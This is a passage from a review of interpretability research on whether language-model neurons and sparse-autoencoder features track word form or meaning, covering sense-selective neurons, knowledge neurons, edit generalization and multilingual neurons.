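These numbers also imply that two uses of the same word in the same sense have an overlap of only about 0.14. Most of the activation pattern evidently depends on something other than the word or its dictionary sense, presumably the rest of the sentence.

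The calculation assumes that form and meaning don't interact. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model and call it small. That is reasonable for GPT-2, but 0.04 would be almost half of the full range in LLaMA-2-70B if they measured both on the same scale. The split for the largest model is therefore only approximate. The ordering of the four conditions doesn't depend on this assumption.

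### Form matters most in early layers

In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first of 12 layers to 0.29 in the last, which by the formula above means form's share of the extra overlap fell from about 87% to about 65%. The decline wasn't perfectly steady. In another model, ELECTRA, the ratio dropped to 0.25 in the middle layers and rose to 0.54 at the end. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, it started at 0.91 and reached a minimum of 0.25.

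We should expect form to have a strong effect in the early layers. The residual stream at a word's position starts as the vector for the word's token, which is the same whatever the word means in the sentence. The model can distinguish the senses only after attention has brought in information from other positions. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLP layers amplify the effect of form, because the ratio is higher in the first layer than in the token vectors. But the increase in GPT-2 is small, from 0.713 to 0.735, and the ratio is below its starting value in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, it is below the starting value from the first layer on.

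Models such as GPT-2 also process text from left to right. In "The plant needs water", nothing before "plant" indicates which sense is meant, so GPT-2 can't distinguish the senses at that position. Some of the measured effect of form must come from sentences like this. BERT and ELECTRA, which can use the whole sentence, have ratios that average 0.40 across layers, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. That difference is in the expected direction but modest. Form still contributes more than meaning even when the model has all the context.

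The results also depend on the text. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, because SemCor draws on texts from the 1960s. Form again outweighed meaning in all three models they tested. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57, ending about twice as high as it did with SemCor.

### Neurons for single words

Earlier studies found individual neurons that respond to one word. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights, and looked for neurons that were active on the same text in all of them. Only 1 to 5% of neurons met their threshold for this similarity. The most common type among these was the "unigram" neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers, and many had near-duplicates that responded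 to the same word.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) used a stricter definition for the OPT family of models. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it was active at least 95% of the times any of those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons. Other neurons detected particular sequences of two or three tokens.

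Most of the groups were variants of one word. For example, one neuron responded to "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Another responded to "he", "him" and "himself", so it covered a pronoun's forms, not just a shared spelling. Voita and colleagues found these detectors in the first half of the models. They suggest that early layers can give common words their own neurons, but later layers have to represent too many fine distinctions to do so.

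Labelling a neuron by what activates it can be misleading about its effect on the output. For example, the "school" neuron's output vector points towards "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", which can all follow "school", and away from "school" and "schools". More than 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from their own tokens. Turning up the "school" neuron would therefore probably make "school" less likely. It might make "district" more likely, which a researcher could mistake for an effect on the topic of education. However, the neuron is in layer 10 of a very deep model, so later layers may change these effects considerably.

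Both studies used older models with ungated neurons, and neither tested ambiguous words systematically. They show that neurons for word forms exist, particularly in early layers, but not how common such neurons are in current models.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

The lexical contribution ratio describes whole layers. To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated Cohen's d between each neuron's activations on the two senses of a word. They called a neuron sense-selective if d was above 2, and sense-blind if d was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. The labels apply to one word at a time, so a neuron that is blind to the senses of "plant" could be selective for those of "bank".

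In the smaller models, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective for a typical word. Some of these may be due to chance. If activations followed a normal distribution and the sense made no difference, about 1.3% of neurons would exceed the threshold for a word with five sentences per sense. With ten sentences per sense, close to the average, only about 0.03% would.

A neuron can be "sense-blind" without responding to a word's form, for example if it is always moderately active. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore looked separately for form detectors, neurons that are consistently active for one word and less active for others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. They present this as independent confirmation, but the selection rule favours sense-blind neurons, because a neuron with very different activations for two senses of a word can't be consistent across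 all uses of that word.

Classifiers trained to identify a word's sense from each group's activations were 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 41.9% with sense-blind neurons and 68.9% with random neurons. With two senses, 41.9% is worse than guessing. This could result from using the same sentences to choose the neurons and to test them, and the paper describes no separate set for this test. The accuracy with random neurons suggests that information about the sense is spread quite widely, rather than confined to the 1% of neurons that are selective.

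A second test supports this. A classifier used GPT-2's neurons to identify the senses of 20 ambiguous words from Wikipedia. It scored 89.8% with the quarter of neurons most selective for sense, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with neurons that individually barely distinguish the senses. Together, those neurons may still distinguish the senses. Part of the 83.6% could also come from one sense being more common than the other.

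A neuron that responds only to the word "plant" may look polysemantic, as if it combined two unrelated concepts, because it is active for both a factory and a garden plant. About 57% of the pairs of ambiguous-word sentences that activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual polysemanticity score for form detectors, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons classified as polysemantic lost that classification. They call this estimate conservative because they counted only the top 50 form detectors for each word.

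### Ablating the neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa used mean ablation to test whether the neurons affect GPT-2's predictions, which differences in activation don't show. For each of 53 ambiguous words, they ablated four groups of 142 neurons spread over all the layers: one selective for sense A, one selective for sense B, one sense-blind and one random. They changed activations only at the ambiguous word's position and measured perplexity on sentences using each sense of the word.

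| Measure | Sense-A neurons ablated | Sense-B neurons ablated | Sense-blind neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity, sense-A sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change in perplexity, sense-B sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes, apart from rounding. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that ablating sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. They evidently averaged 0.66 and 2.52 to get 1.59, then divided by 0.24.

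The average combines two very different results. The sense-B neurons were 10.5 times as specific as the sense-blind ones, but the sense-A neurons were only 2.8 times as specific. Nothing in the design explains such a large difference, so a few words with large changes may account for the sense-B figure.

Random neurons are also a better baseline than sense-blind ones, which Ait Hou and Hwa chose because they don't distinguish the senses. The average specificity is 5 times that of random neurons, and the specificity of the sense-A neurons is about twice that of random neurons. Ablating random neurons lowered perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase from ablating the sense-A neurons. Evidently, perplexity can change by about half a point for reasons unrelated to the word's senses. Only the increase of 2.62 is clearly larger than that, and the table gives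 no margins of error.

The effects on the full distribution of next tokens were tiny. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons produced a KL divergence three to five times as large as ablating sense-blind or random ones, but the values were only between 0.0001 and 0.001. If two tokens were equally likely, a divergence of 0.001 would mean that the probability of one fell from 50% to about 48%. Shilov and colleagues required a divergence of at least 0.7 before they called a group of neurons necessary. In the models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio between sense-selective and other neurons fell to between 1.2 and 2.1. No neurons were ablated in the 70-billion-parameter model.

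Results for single words have a similar problem. For "match", ablating sense-selective neurons in one layer was 5.5 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, but specificity was only about 0.055 for the selective neurons and 0.010 for the sense-blind ones.

A test of individual words gives somewhat better evidence. For "bank", Ait Hou and Hwa used words such as "loan" and "account" as signs of the financial sense, and "river" and "shore" as signs of the riverside sense. On held-out sentences, GPT-2 favoured the words for the correct sense 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. The selective neurons seem to help GPT-2 use a word's sense when it predicts later words.

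However, "loan" and "account" are related to "bank" by topic; they aren't synonyms for it. The experiment doesn't show whether ablating the neurons for the financial sense would also affect predictions after "lender". Such an effect would be much stronger evidence that the neurons represent a meaning, because they would have the same role for a different word.

Ait Hou and Hwa also applied the distinction to model editing with ROME, which changes weights in an MLP layer to alter a particular prediction. They edited the prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the edit spared the other sense. The selectivity score was 0.519 for ordinary edits, 0.540 for edits restricted to sense-selective neurons, and 0.512 for those restricted to sense-blind neurons. The improvement was statistically significant but very small.

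### A lexical identity subspace

If neurons respond to word form in a similar way across many words, removing a few shared directions from their activations should reduce the effect. To find these directions, Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words with synonyms and subtracted each synonym's average activations from the word's. Because the two words mean roughly the same thing, the difference should mostly reflect word identity. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and they call the space of these directions the lexical identity subspace.

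In GPT-2, removing the top 20 of 3,072 directions reduced the lexical contribution ratio for these words from 0.65 to 0.41. In Pythia-1B, the ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.29. With 50 directions removed, synonyms overlapped more than different senses of the same word did.

The test is partly circular, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that word identity occupies a small, separate part of the activations. The differences between 62 words and their synonyms can vary along at most 62 directions. Removing 50 of those directions would eliminate most of the difference between each word and its synonym, even if no general subspace for word identity existed. The paper doesn't describe a test on other words, which would show whether such a subspace exists.

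The published numbers also contain an error. The table shows that removing 20 directions in GPT-2 raised the overlap for the same word by 0.019 and lowered the overlap for synonyms by 0.054. Those changes would widen the gap between them from 0.119 to 0.192, but the table shows it narrowing to 0.047. The sizes would fit if the signs were reversed. The accompanying text explains the signs as printed, so the error is more than a typo in the table.

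### Sparse autoencoders also mix senses

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. Ait Hou and Hwa found that in existing SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its two senses. An SAE with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000, so having more features doesn't seem to solve the problem.

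Ait Hou and Hwa describe a GPT-2 feature that failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". An automatic labelling system had described it as a feature for adverbs and adjectives of sound or scale. They say it encodes word form instead, but this seems unlikely, because the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs and the 232 words have no form in common. The example shows that the automatic label was wrong, and also that a feature can fail to distinguish a word's senses without detecting any particular word.

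A feature that is easy to describe may not depend on anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe what each feature responded to, then scored how well it could use that description to recognise the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, especially in larger models, the scores for the random and trained models were similar.

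A random network can produce such features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. "Dog" leads to similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for "dog", and "the word dog" is an accurate description of it. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped to about chance.

They measured how much each feature depends on single tokens by calculating the entropy of its activation across tokens. If a feature is active only on "dog", its entropy is zero. If its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. In trained models, entropy generally rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on particular tokens. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that most of their features remained active on only one or a few tokens.

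Entropy is an indirect measure, because a feature that responds to eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one that responds to eight synonyms. Still, its increase in trained models fits the declining influence of word form that Ait Hou and Hwa found in MLP neurons. The increase also suggests that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept, unless the feature responds to several words with the same meaning.

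Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used trained language models but fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when researchers used their features to edit specific facts. The usual scores are therefore poor at showing whether an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. The restricted SAEs' features may still have been meaningful, because other parts of these SAEs could still learn.

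### Features for words with related meanings

Some neurons and features also respond to words that have little spelling in common. Gurnee and colleagues found MLP neurons that were most active on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. "Tokyo" looks no more like "Osaka" than like "Toronto", so a neuron for Japan must depend on something other than word form, which could be the places themselves or the kinds of text that mention them.

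The clearest examples involving synonyms and translations are SAE features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They call the features "neurons", but these are not MLP neurons. Some features responded to a word and its translations, such as "home", Spanish "hogar", Norwegian "hjem" and German "zuhause", or "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Shared spelling can't explain these groups, because several of the words have almost no letters in common.

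Sometimes a family of meanings appeared only among tokens that activated two features at once. One such group contained words for "popular" or "famous" in several languages. A language model wrote a rule to describe the group, and the rule classified new tokens with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The rules for tokens that activated only one of the two features did no better than chance, so "popular or famous" would not be an adequate label for either feature alone.

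Zhang and colleagues tested 120 pairs of features that were active together much more often than expected, and found a good rule for the overlap in 37 of them. Not all of these overlaps were families of synonyms, since one contained verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing and deleting. "Add" and "delete" are opposites, so the overlap seems to represent a category of actions. If a researcher boosted this overlap and tested only "add", "insert" and "attach", the result would look like an effect on synonyms.

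The same SAEs also had features for spelling. One responded to tokens containing "st", such as "stasis", "isStatic" and "estanding". A single model can therefore have both features for form and features for meaning. Many other features are hard to describe at all. In a random sample of features, only 26% had a rule that passed a test on new tokens.

These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Zhang and colleagues gave the model isolated tokens rather than sentences. Their method therefore can't detect whether a feature for "home" responds equally to a family home and a website's home page. They also measured only what activates the features. Testing whether turning up the "home" feature makes the model more likely to output "hogar" would require an intervention.

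## Do the effects carry over to synonyms, paraphrases and translations?

Some neurons help a model answer questions about "hot" or "cold" in up to nine languages, which shared spelling can't explain. There is much less evidence that switching off such neurons affects a word's synonyms and translations. Most experiments that reword a text keep some of its words, and an edit to one fact often doesn't carry over to a synonym.

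### How much of the wording changes

If ablating some neurons has the same effect on a text and on its paraphrase or translation, the neurons probably don't depend on the words that changed, but they may still depend on words that both versions share.

| Change to "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" | New wording | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase it | Canada's capital is Ottawa | "Canada", "capital" and "Ottawa" |
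| Translate it into French | La capitale du Canada est Ottawa | "Canada", "Ottawa" and most of "capital" |
| Translate it into Chinese | 加拿大的首都是渥太华 | None of the spelling |

A neuron that only raises the logit of "Ottawa" would matter equally in the original sentence and the first two rewordings, so neither rewording can show whether a neuron encodes the fact or only promotes the token. Names usually keep their spelling between languages that share an alphabet, and cognates such as "capital" and "capitale" may begin with the same token. An effect that carries over to Chinese is much stronger evidence that the neuron encodes the fact, because Chinese uses a different script.

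### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), by Damai Dai and colleagues, introduced the idea that a few neurons store a fact, however it is worded. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. According to *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), by Niu, Liu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues traced each fact to two to five MLP neurons, typically in the model's top layers.

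They scored neurons by integrated gradients. If $h_i$ is a neuron's normal activation and $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $v$, the score is

$$\alpha_i = h_i\int_0^1 P'(\gamma h_i)\,d\gamma,$$

where $P'$ is the slope of $P$. Gradient times activation uses only the slope at the normal activation, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Suppose that the probability of "Ottawa" is 0.2 at an activation of 0, rises to 0.8 at an activation of 2, and then stays there. If the neuron's normal activation is 5, the slope is zero, and so is gradient times activation. The integral adds up the slope all the way from 0 to 5 and gives 0.6. This is exactly how much the probability would fall if a researcher set this one neuron to zero. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the slope at several evenly spaced points.

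A neuron might score highly on one prompt only because it responds to a phrase such as "the capital of". Dai and colleagues therefore wrote an average of 8.63 prompts for each relation and kept the neurons that recurred across them. Niu and colleagues used a version of this method that keeps a neuron if it reaches at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts. They then adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remained.

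This filter removes neurons that depend on one phrasing. But every prompt about this fact contains "Canada" and has "Ottawa" as its answer, so a neuron for either word could pass. The selection is also circular unless a researcher then tests the neurons on new wordings.

When Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the correct answer became less likely and the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on other facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, then suppressed and amplified the neurons it found. For each operation, they divided the average change in the probability of the correct answer by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. They added the two ratios, so a total of 2 would mean the neurons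 affected both facts equally.

The totals for Dai and colleagues' method were between 3.9 and 5.6, so on average the target fact changed two to three times as much as the unrelated one. The neurons were somewhat selective, but changing them also affected other facts.

### Two neurons for "this", "that", "these" and "those"

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. BERT fills in a missing word from the text on both sides, and in "Carl cures ___ horses" it should prefer "those" to "that". They took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", and put each into 1,000 sentences.

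The search found the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". It found another neuron for at least three quarters of the combinations with "this" or "that". The search therefore linked grammar, like facts, to a few neurons, and both sets were in the top layers.

The researchers then set each neuron to zero and measured the effect on words they had not used in the search. Zeroing the plural neuron made "two", "both", "several" and "various" less likely and most singular words, such as "one" and "every", more likely. Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, except on "single", "unique" and "sole".

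This is a real effect on a family of words, and spelling can't explain it, because "several" looks nothing like "those". However, the two words probably have similar unembedding vectors, and Niu and colleagues don't report comparing this neuron with others that affect "those" equally strongly.

The result also depends on which word is missing. When BERT had to predict the noun, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", the search returned dozens of neurons each for singular and plural, instead of one each. This suggests the plural neuron helps choose a determiner and doesn't represent plurality in general.

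Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although the word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar. That inference seems too quick, because both explanations predict the effect. "Scattered" is more common before plural nouns, so even a model with a perfect representation of plurality should give it more probability there.

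These shifts in probability seldom changed the model's choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the sentences before the intervention and 94.8% after it. In three similar tests, accuracy fell by 2 to 2.7 percentage points. Edits often failed to change the model's factual answers too. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

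However, an unchanged choice is weak evidence that the neurons don't matter, because BERT may have scored the right word far above the alternatives or had redundant neurons for it.

### How far an edited fact reaches

Niu and colleagues also checked whether an edited fact extends to synonyms and to the reverse of the same statement. They used ROME, which edits weights and not activations, so the results bear only indirectly on neuron-level interventions. On the original prompts, ROME produced the new answer 96 to 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. Three examples from GPT-2 XL show how narrow the edits were:

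- After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for "my toothache". For "my tooth pain" and "my odontalgia", it still recommended a dentist.
- After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".
- After an edit from "are" to "is" for the subject "The authors", the model still used "are" for "The pilots".

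On larger sets of facts, scores were much lower for synonyms and reversed statements than for the original prompts. The synonym test used words related by derivation rather than true synonyms. For example, the researchers changed the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics and checked whether the model would then call him a linguist. The low scores are more striking because the two words share most of their letters.

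Simple paraphrases are an easier test than related facts. In an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Niu and colleagues, edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time but to related facts only about 50% of the time. An example of a related fact is the city where someone studied. If an edit changes a model's answer for the university from Trinity College to Harvard, its answer for the city should change from Dublin to Boston.

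Before the edit, GPT-2 XL answered "dentist" for all three wordings. ROME attached a new answer to one of them and left the other two unchanged. This doesn't show that the original model handled "toothache" and "tooth pain" separately. Ablation could affect more wordings, because removing a neuron that all three depend on would affect all three.

### Patterns of word use or knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", which are complex patterns of word use, rather than knowledge. Their results do undermine the common inference that a fact is stored in the few neurons a search finds for it, because the same search finds a few neurons for grammar just as readily. Changing a prediction also doesn't show that everything the model represents about Canada has changed.

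The results don't rule out that the model as a whole represents facts, for example through many neurons and attention heads together. Niu and colleagues recommend studying how attention and the different layers work together. A "pattern of word use" can also be quite abstract. For example, a neuron that promotes plural determiners holds a pattern that no single word form defines.

Another experiment suggests that some units are more specific to grammar than word co-occurrence would predict. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) studied whether a model chooses "observes" or "observe" after "The doctor near the cars". They counted 9,984 "neurons" in multilingual BERT. Since that is 13 times 768, these are probably coordinates of the residual stream at 13 depths, not MLP neurons.

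They set one unit at a time to the value it has for "The doctors near the cars", rather than ablating it, and left the others unchanged. They measured the relative change in the ratio of the probability of "observe" to that of "observes". If the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.5. For each sentence structure, they kept the 30 units with the largest effects.

In multilingual BERT, many of the top units were the same whether the verb directly followed its subject or came after a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. Two random sets of 30 units would share at least one unit only about 9% of the time. These top units had almost no overlap with those for familiar word pairs, such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", or for plausible descriptions, such as a red apple.

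So these units don't just detect frequent word pairs. But the agreement tests measured verbs, while the other tests measured nouns and adjectives, so the top units may differ only because they promote different kinds of word. The word pairs also don't cover looser associations, such as the one between "scattered" and plural nouns. The two studies are compatible, because a unit can track grammatical number in many kinds of sentence and still affect every word whose frequency depends on number.

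Large effects in these experiments don't always reflect how a model normally behaves. In multilingual BERT, changing the subject's number in the text often had almost no effect on the choice of verb form. But swapping the values of only the most influential units could increase the ratio between the two forms' probabilities several hundredfold. Mueller and colleagues attribute this difference to many other units with small effects in the opposite direction.

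They also found that in XGLM, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right, the top agreement units for English and French overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, but much less than those for different structures within one language. In multilingual BERT, most of the overlaps between languages were not significant. Most agreement units therefore seem to be specific to one language.

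### Neurons that contribute in several languages

A neuron that is active on a word and its translations doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer in any language. To estimate these effects, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, using 54 prompts in total. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the five highest logits. They then looked for neurons whose contributions depended on the language, the word in the question, or an attribute such as temperature.

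Each neuron's score was its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random prompt from a group, such as the nine questions about "hot", scores higher on that neuron than a random prompt from outside the group. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Hundreds of neurons separated the languages well, and tens separated the words or attributes.

| Automatic label | Layer | Prompts | AUROC | Average contribution, these prompts | Average contribution, other prompts |
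|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kalter", "kaltes", "fria" | 2 | "cold" | 0.943 | 2.65% | 0.01% |
| "calent", "calore", "insel" | 2 | "hot" | 1.000 | 1.38% | 0.00% |
| "hot" and its variants | 16 | "hot" | 1.000 | 1.66% | 0.00% |
| The unit °C | 14 | "hot" and "cold" | 1.000 | 1.04% | 0.00% |

"Kalter" and "kaltes" are forms of the German word for "cold", and "fria" is Spanish. The neuron's score of 0.943 is about what it would get if it contributed in only eight of the nine languages. A score of 1 for "hot" means the neuron contributed more to every question about "hot", including those in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, than to any other question. These words have no common spelling.

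Chance can't explain a perfect score either. If a neuron's contributions ranked the 54 prompts at random, the nine about "hot" would take the top nine places about once in five billion tries, and the model has fewer than half a million neurons.

Every question about "hot" has "cold" as its answer, so these neurons could either represent the word in the question or help produce the answer. The first is more likely for the neurons in layer 2, since 29 of the model's 32 layers come after them. The full results are also less tidy than the labels imply. The neuron with the largest average contribution to the questions about "hot" (5.2%) has a label about the word "is", and the one with the largest for "cold" (5.87%) has a label about lists.

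Arora and colleagues repeated an experiment from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). That study used features learned by a network trained to reproduce the computation of a Claude 3.5 model's MLP layers, and found separate features for the language, the word and the attribute. Arora and colleagues found the same three groups among individual neurons in Llama, so the groups are not just a by-product of training the features. Using the neurons and their labels, they did not find a single component for the relation "opposite of" that appeared in every prompt.

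Arora and colleagues report no intervention on the antonym neurons, so it is unknown whether switching off the "kalter" neuron would make the right answer less likely in German, Spanish or Hindi. They did intervene on neurons in their English questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, they sorted 23 neurons with meaningful labels into six groups and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer in a way that matched the group's label. The method can evidently find neurons that affect the model's answers, but this test used only English.

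### Switching off a fact in two languages

Chen and colleagues changed neurons and measured the effect in more than one language. They searched for each fact's knowledge neurons twice, once with an English prompt and once with a Chinese one, and called the neurons found both times "language-independent". The table uses the same score as before, where 2 means that an unrelated fact changed as much as the target.

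| Fact tested in | Neurons changed | Multilingual BERT | Multilingual GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Those for the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| English | Language-independent | 2.36 | 2.54 |
| English | Those for each language in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Chinese | Those for the other language | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Chinese | Language-independent | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Chinese | Those for each language in turn | 4.09 | 3.65 |

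Changing the neurons for one language affected the fact in the other language only slightly more than it affected an unrelated fact. So most of the neurons the search finds for an English fact seem to be tied to English. Changing the language-independent neurons had a large and fairly specific effect in Chinese but added little in English. In Chinese, changing both languages' neurons in turn worked worse than changing the language-independent ones, as Chen and colleagues stress, but in English it worked considerably better.

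The Chinese result is the best evidence so far that some neurons matter for a fact in two unrelated languages. But the researchers chose neurons that affected each fact in both languages, then apparently tested them on the same facts. The unrelated facts used for comparison were also of a different type. A neuron that promotes city names would affect "The capital of Tanzania is" more than a question about someone's employer, even if it had nothing to do with Tanzania. The capital of Kenya would have been a better comparison. Testing the neurons in a third language would also have helped show whether their effect is independent of language.

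In the same models, Chen and colleagues found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which can substitute for each other. They first kept neurons that barely lowered the probability of the correct answer when removed individually, then picked pairs of these that lowered it a lot when removed together. They tested only pairs because the number of larger combinations grows too quickly. Single-language BERT and GPT-2 models also had such pairs, so this redundancy doesn't come from storing each fact once per language.

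As with the neurons for words after "an", the softmax function could produce part of this pattern. Whatever its cause, the pattern complicates tests of translation. If switching off an "Ottawa" neuron changes the English answer but not the Chinese one, the neuron may still contribute to the Chinese answer, but another neuron compensates when it is off.

### Neurons for a language

Other researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one language whatever the text is about. If a model represents the language and the concept separately, changing these neurons should turn "perro" into "dog" without changing the meaning.

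In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Kojima and colleagues identified language-specific neurons. Changing these neurons could steer a model's output into a chosen language, according to *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025). *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) reports a similar effect for almost every language it tested, although perplexity rose as more neurons were activated. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), adding to the activations of such neurons controlled the output language and improved performance on several multilingual tasks. The fluency of the resulting text remained unclear.

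Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in a later paper, *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, which tested models trained to follow instructions, using prompts that named the language to use. On average, the intervention reduced output in the wrong language by 0.83% and improved performance by 0.1%, but the results varied between models and tasks. The intervention made tokens of the target language more likely, but in most cases not enough to become the top prediction.

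The difference may arise partly because a model generating text without instructions can easily switch languages, whereas an explicit request for French already produces much of the effect the neurons could have. Xie and colleagues also found that the intervention changed the text's meaning and that this was hard to avoid, so the neurons they used evidently encoded more than language.

The choice of ablation can also hide an effect. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), setting one model's English neurons to zero did no detectable damage to its predictions of English text, but replacing their activations with their averages on other languages did. On English text, the neurons' average activations were within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zero was a normal value for them. In every other combination of model and language,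 the averages were 1.7 to 2 standard deviations from zero.

*CRANE* (2026) tests whether neurons matter for one language in particular by comparing the drop in performance in that language with the largest drop in any other. By this measure, the neurons it found in Llama 2 7B were selective for a language but not exclusive to it. The answer can also depend on how researchers rank the neurons, as the audit by Wu and colleagues showed for Chinese and English.

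Researchers could apply the same comparison to concepts. They could use German and Spanish questions about "cold" to select neurons, switch those neurons off, and ask the model in Hindi for the opposites of "cold" and "fast". If this lowered the logit of the right answer much more for "cold" than for "fast", and more than switching off equally active neurons from the same layers did, the selected neurons would matter for the concept in a language not used to select them.

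## Does a neuron stand for one concept, several, or a chain of related ones?

Three studies from October and November 2026 suggest that most neurons in current language models have one main function or a few related ones, at least when they are strongly active. That function isn't always to represent a concept. One of the clearest examples is a neuron that promotes the word "John" in contexts that have almost nothing else in common.

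How many concepts a neuron represents affects how we should interpret experiments on word families. If a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, switching it off may also affect unrelated words that the researcher never measures. Results are also hard to interpret if a neuron first detects a word's spelling and later in training comes to detect its meaning. Such a neuron depends on spelling in some sentences and on meaning in others, so it may be wrong to ask which one it represents.

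### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many researchers have held for years that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still describe these polysemantic neurons as widespread, and argue that methods that explain a neuron in a single pass miss some of its meanings.

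In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for this view, some of which he helped produce. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

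He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from what it already detects into something related, then from there into something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

Different kinds of similarity link these steps. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, while "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning. If a researcher found this neuron through "diy" and tested it on "do it yourself", they would see it respond to a paraphrase, which normally counts as evidence that a neuron stands for a concept. If they tested it on an unrelated word containing "iy", they might see it respond to spelling. None of the five readings of a family effect fits this neuron well, because each assumes that a single relation connects all the words.

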